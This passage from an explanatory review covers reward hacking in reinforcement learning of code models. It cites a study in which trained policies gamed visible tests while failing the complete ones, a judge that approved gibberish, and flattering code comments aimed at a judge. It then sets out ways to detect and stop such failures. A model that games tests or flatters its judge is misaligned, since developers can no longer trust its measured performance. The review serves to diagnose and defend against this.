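Venkatkrishna and colleagues did not train policies with these judges. SWE-World trained policies with its own judge, which stayed stable with reasoning but failed without it. Reasoning lowers the risk but does not remove it, since the mathematics judge that approved gibberish was also a reasoning model.

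### Stopping in time

A developer can also end the run before the true score falls. Gao and colleagues found that the common penalty for drifting from the starting model worked like early stopping. The true score leveled off earlier, but at any given distance from the starting model, it was the same as without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Early stopping depends on measuring true quality during training. For code, a few hundred problems with good tests are enough to catch a collapse. With 500 problems, one answer to each and a pass rate of 40%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. A fall of ten points would be obvious, but detecting a slow decline of one or two points would take more problems or more answers per problem. Stopping somewhat early is safer than training well past the peak because it loses less quality.

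### Policies game tests too

Reward hacking can also happen without a learned judge. *hacktrace* (2026) trained a policy ten times with ordinary GRPO in a setting designed to bring out reward hacking. In seven runs, the final policy passed the visible tests on 90 to 100% of the problems but passed the complete tests on only 1.7%. Two other runs collapsed, and the last solved no problems. The results show that a reward from actually running code can be almost useless as a measure of whether the code works. Because the setting was designed to produce this behaviour, they don't show how often it happens in ordinary training.

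The researchers then added a penalty from a learned detector of such behaviour. One run with the penalty passed the complete tests on 38% of problems, but at least two others still ended in hacking. Here a learned model was used to keep the tests from being exploited, the reverse of the gate in ReCode.

### How each failure comes to light

Only some of these failures are visible from the reward curve alone. The curve looks like success both when a model overoptimises against a learned judge and when it games a test suite.

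| Failure | What the training reward does | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Overoptimised judge | Keeps rising | Tests on held-out problems |
| Collapse, as with Skywork | Falls | The reward itself, or response length |
| Judge that overlooks broken code | Hardly changes | The share of answers that parse |
| Judge that has forgotten an old fault | May not change | A stored set of old failures |
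| Gamed tests | Keeps rising | Tests the policy never trained on |

A developer who trains on a judge can use tests as an independent check, because the policy has not been rewarded for passing them. A developer who trains on tests needs a different kind of test or a reader to check the outputs, because more tests of the same kind may miss the same errors, which can then go unnoticed for the whole training run.

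Where no tests exist, a second judge may have to check the trained model. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) trained models to build web pages using scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5, then evaluated them with Claude Opus 4.6. Another judge compared only images of the finished pages, so a policy could not win the comparison with flattering comments in the code. However, the two Claude models come from the same company and may overrate some of the same things.

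Once developers find a fault, a test is usually easier to repair than a learned judge. They can read the failing case, correct or replace it, and rerun every stored program to see which rewards change. A judge has no single line to correct, so developers have to collect examples, retrain it and check that it hasn't become worse at something else.
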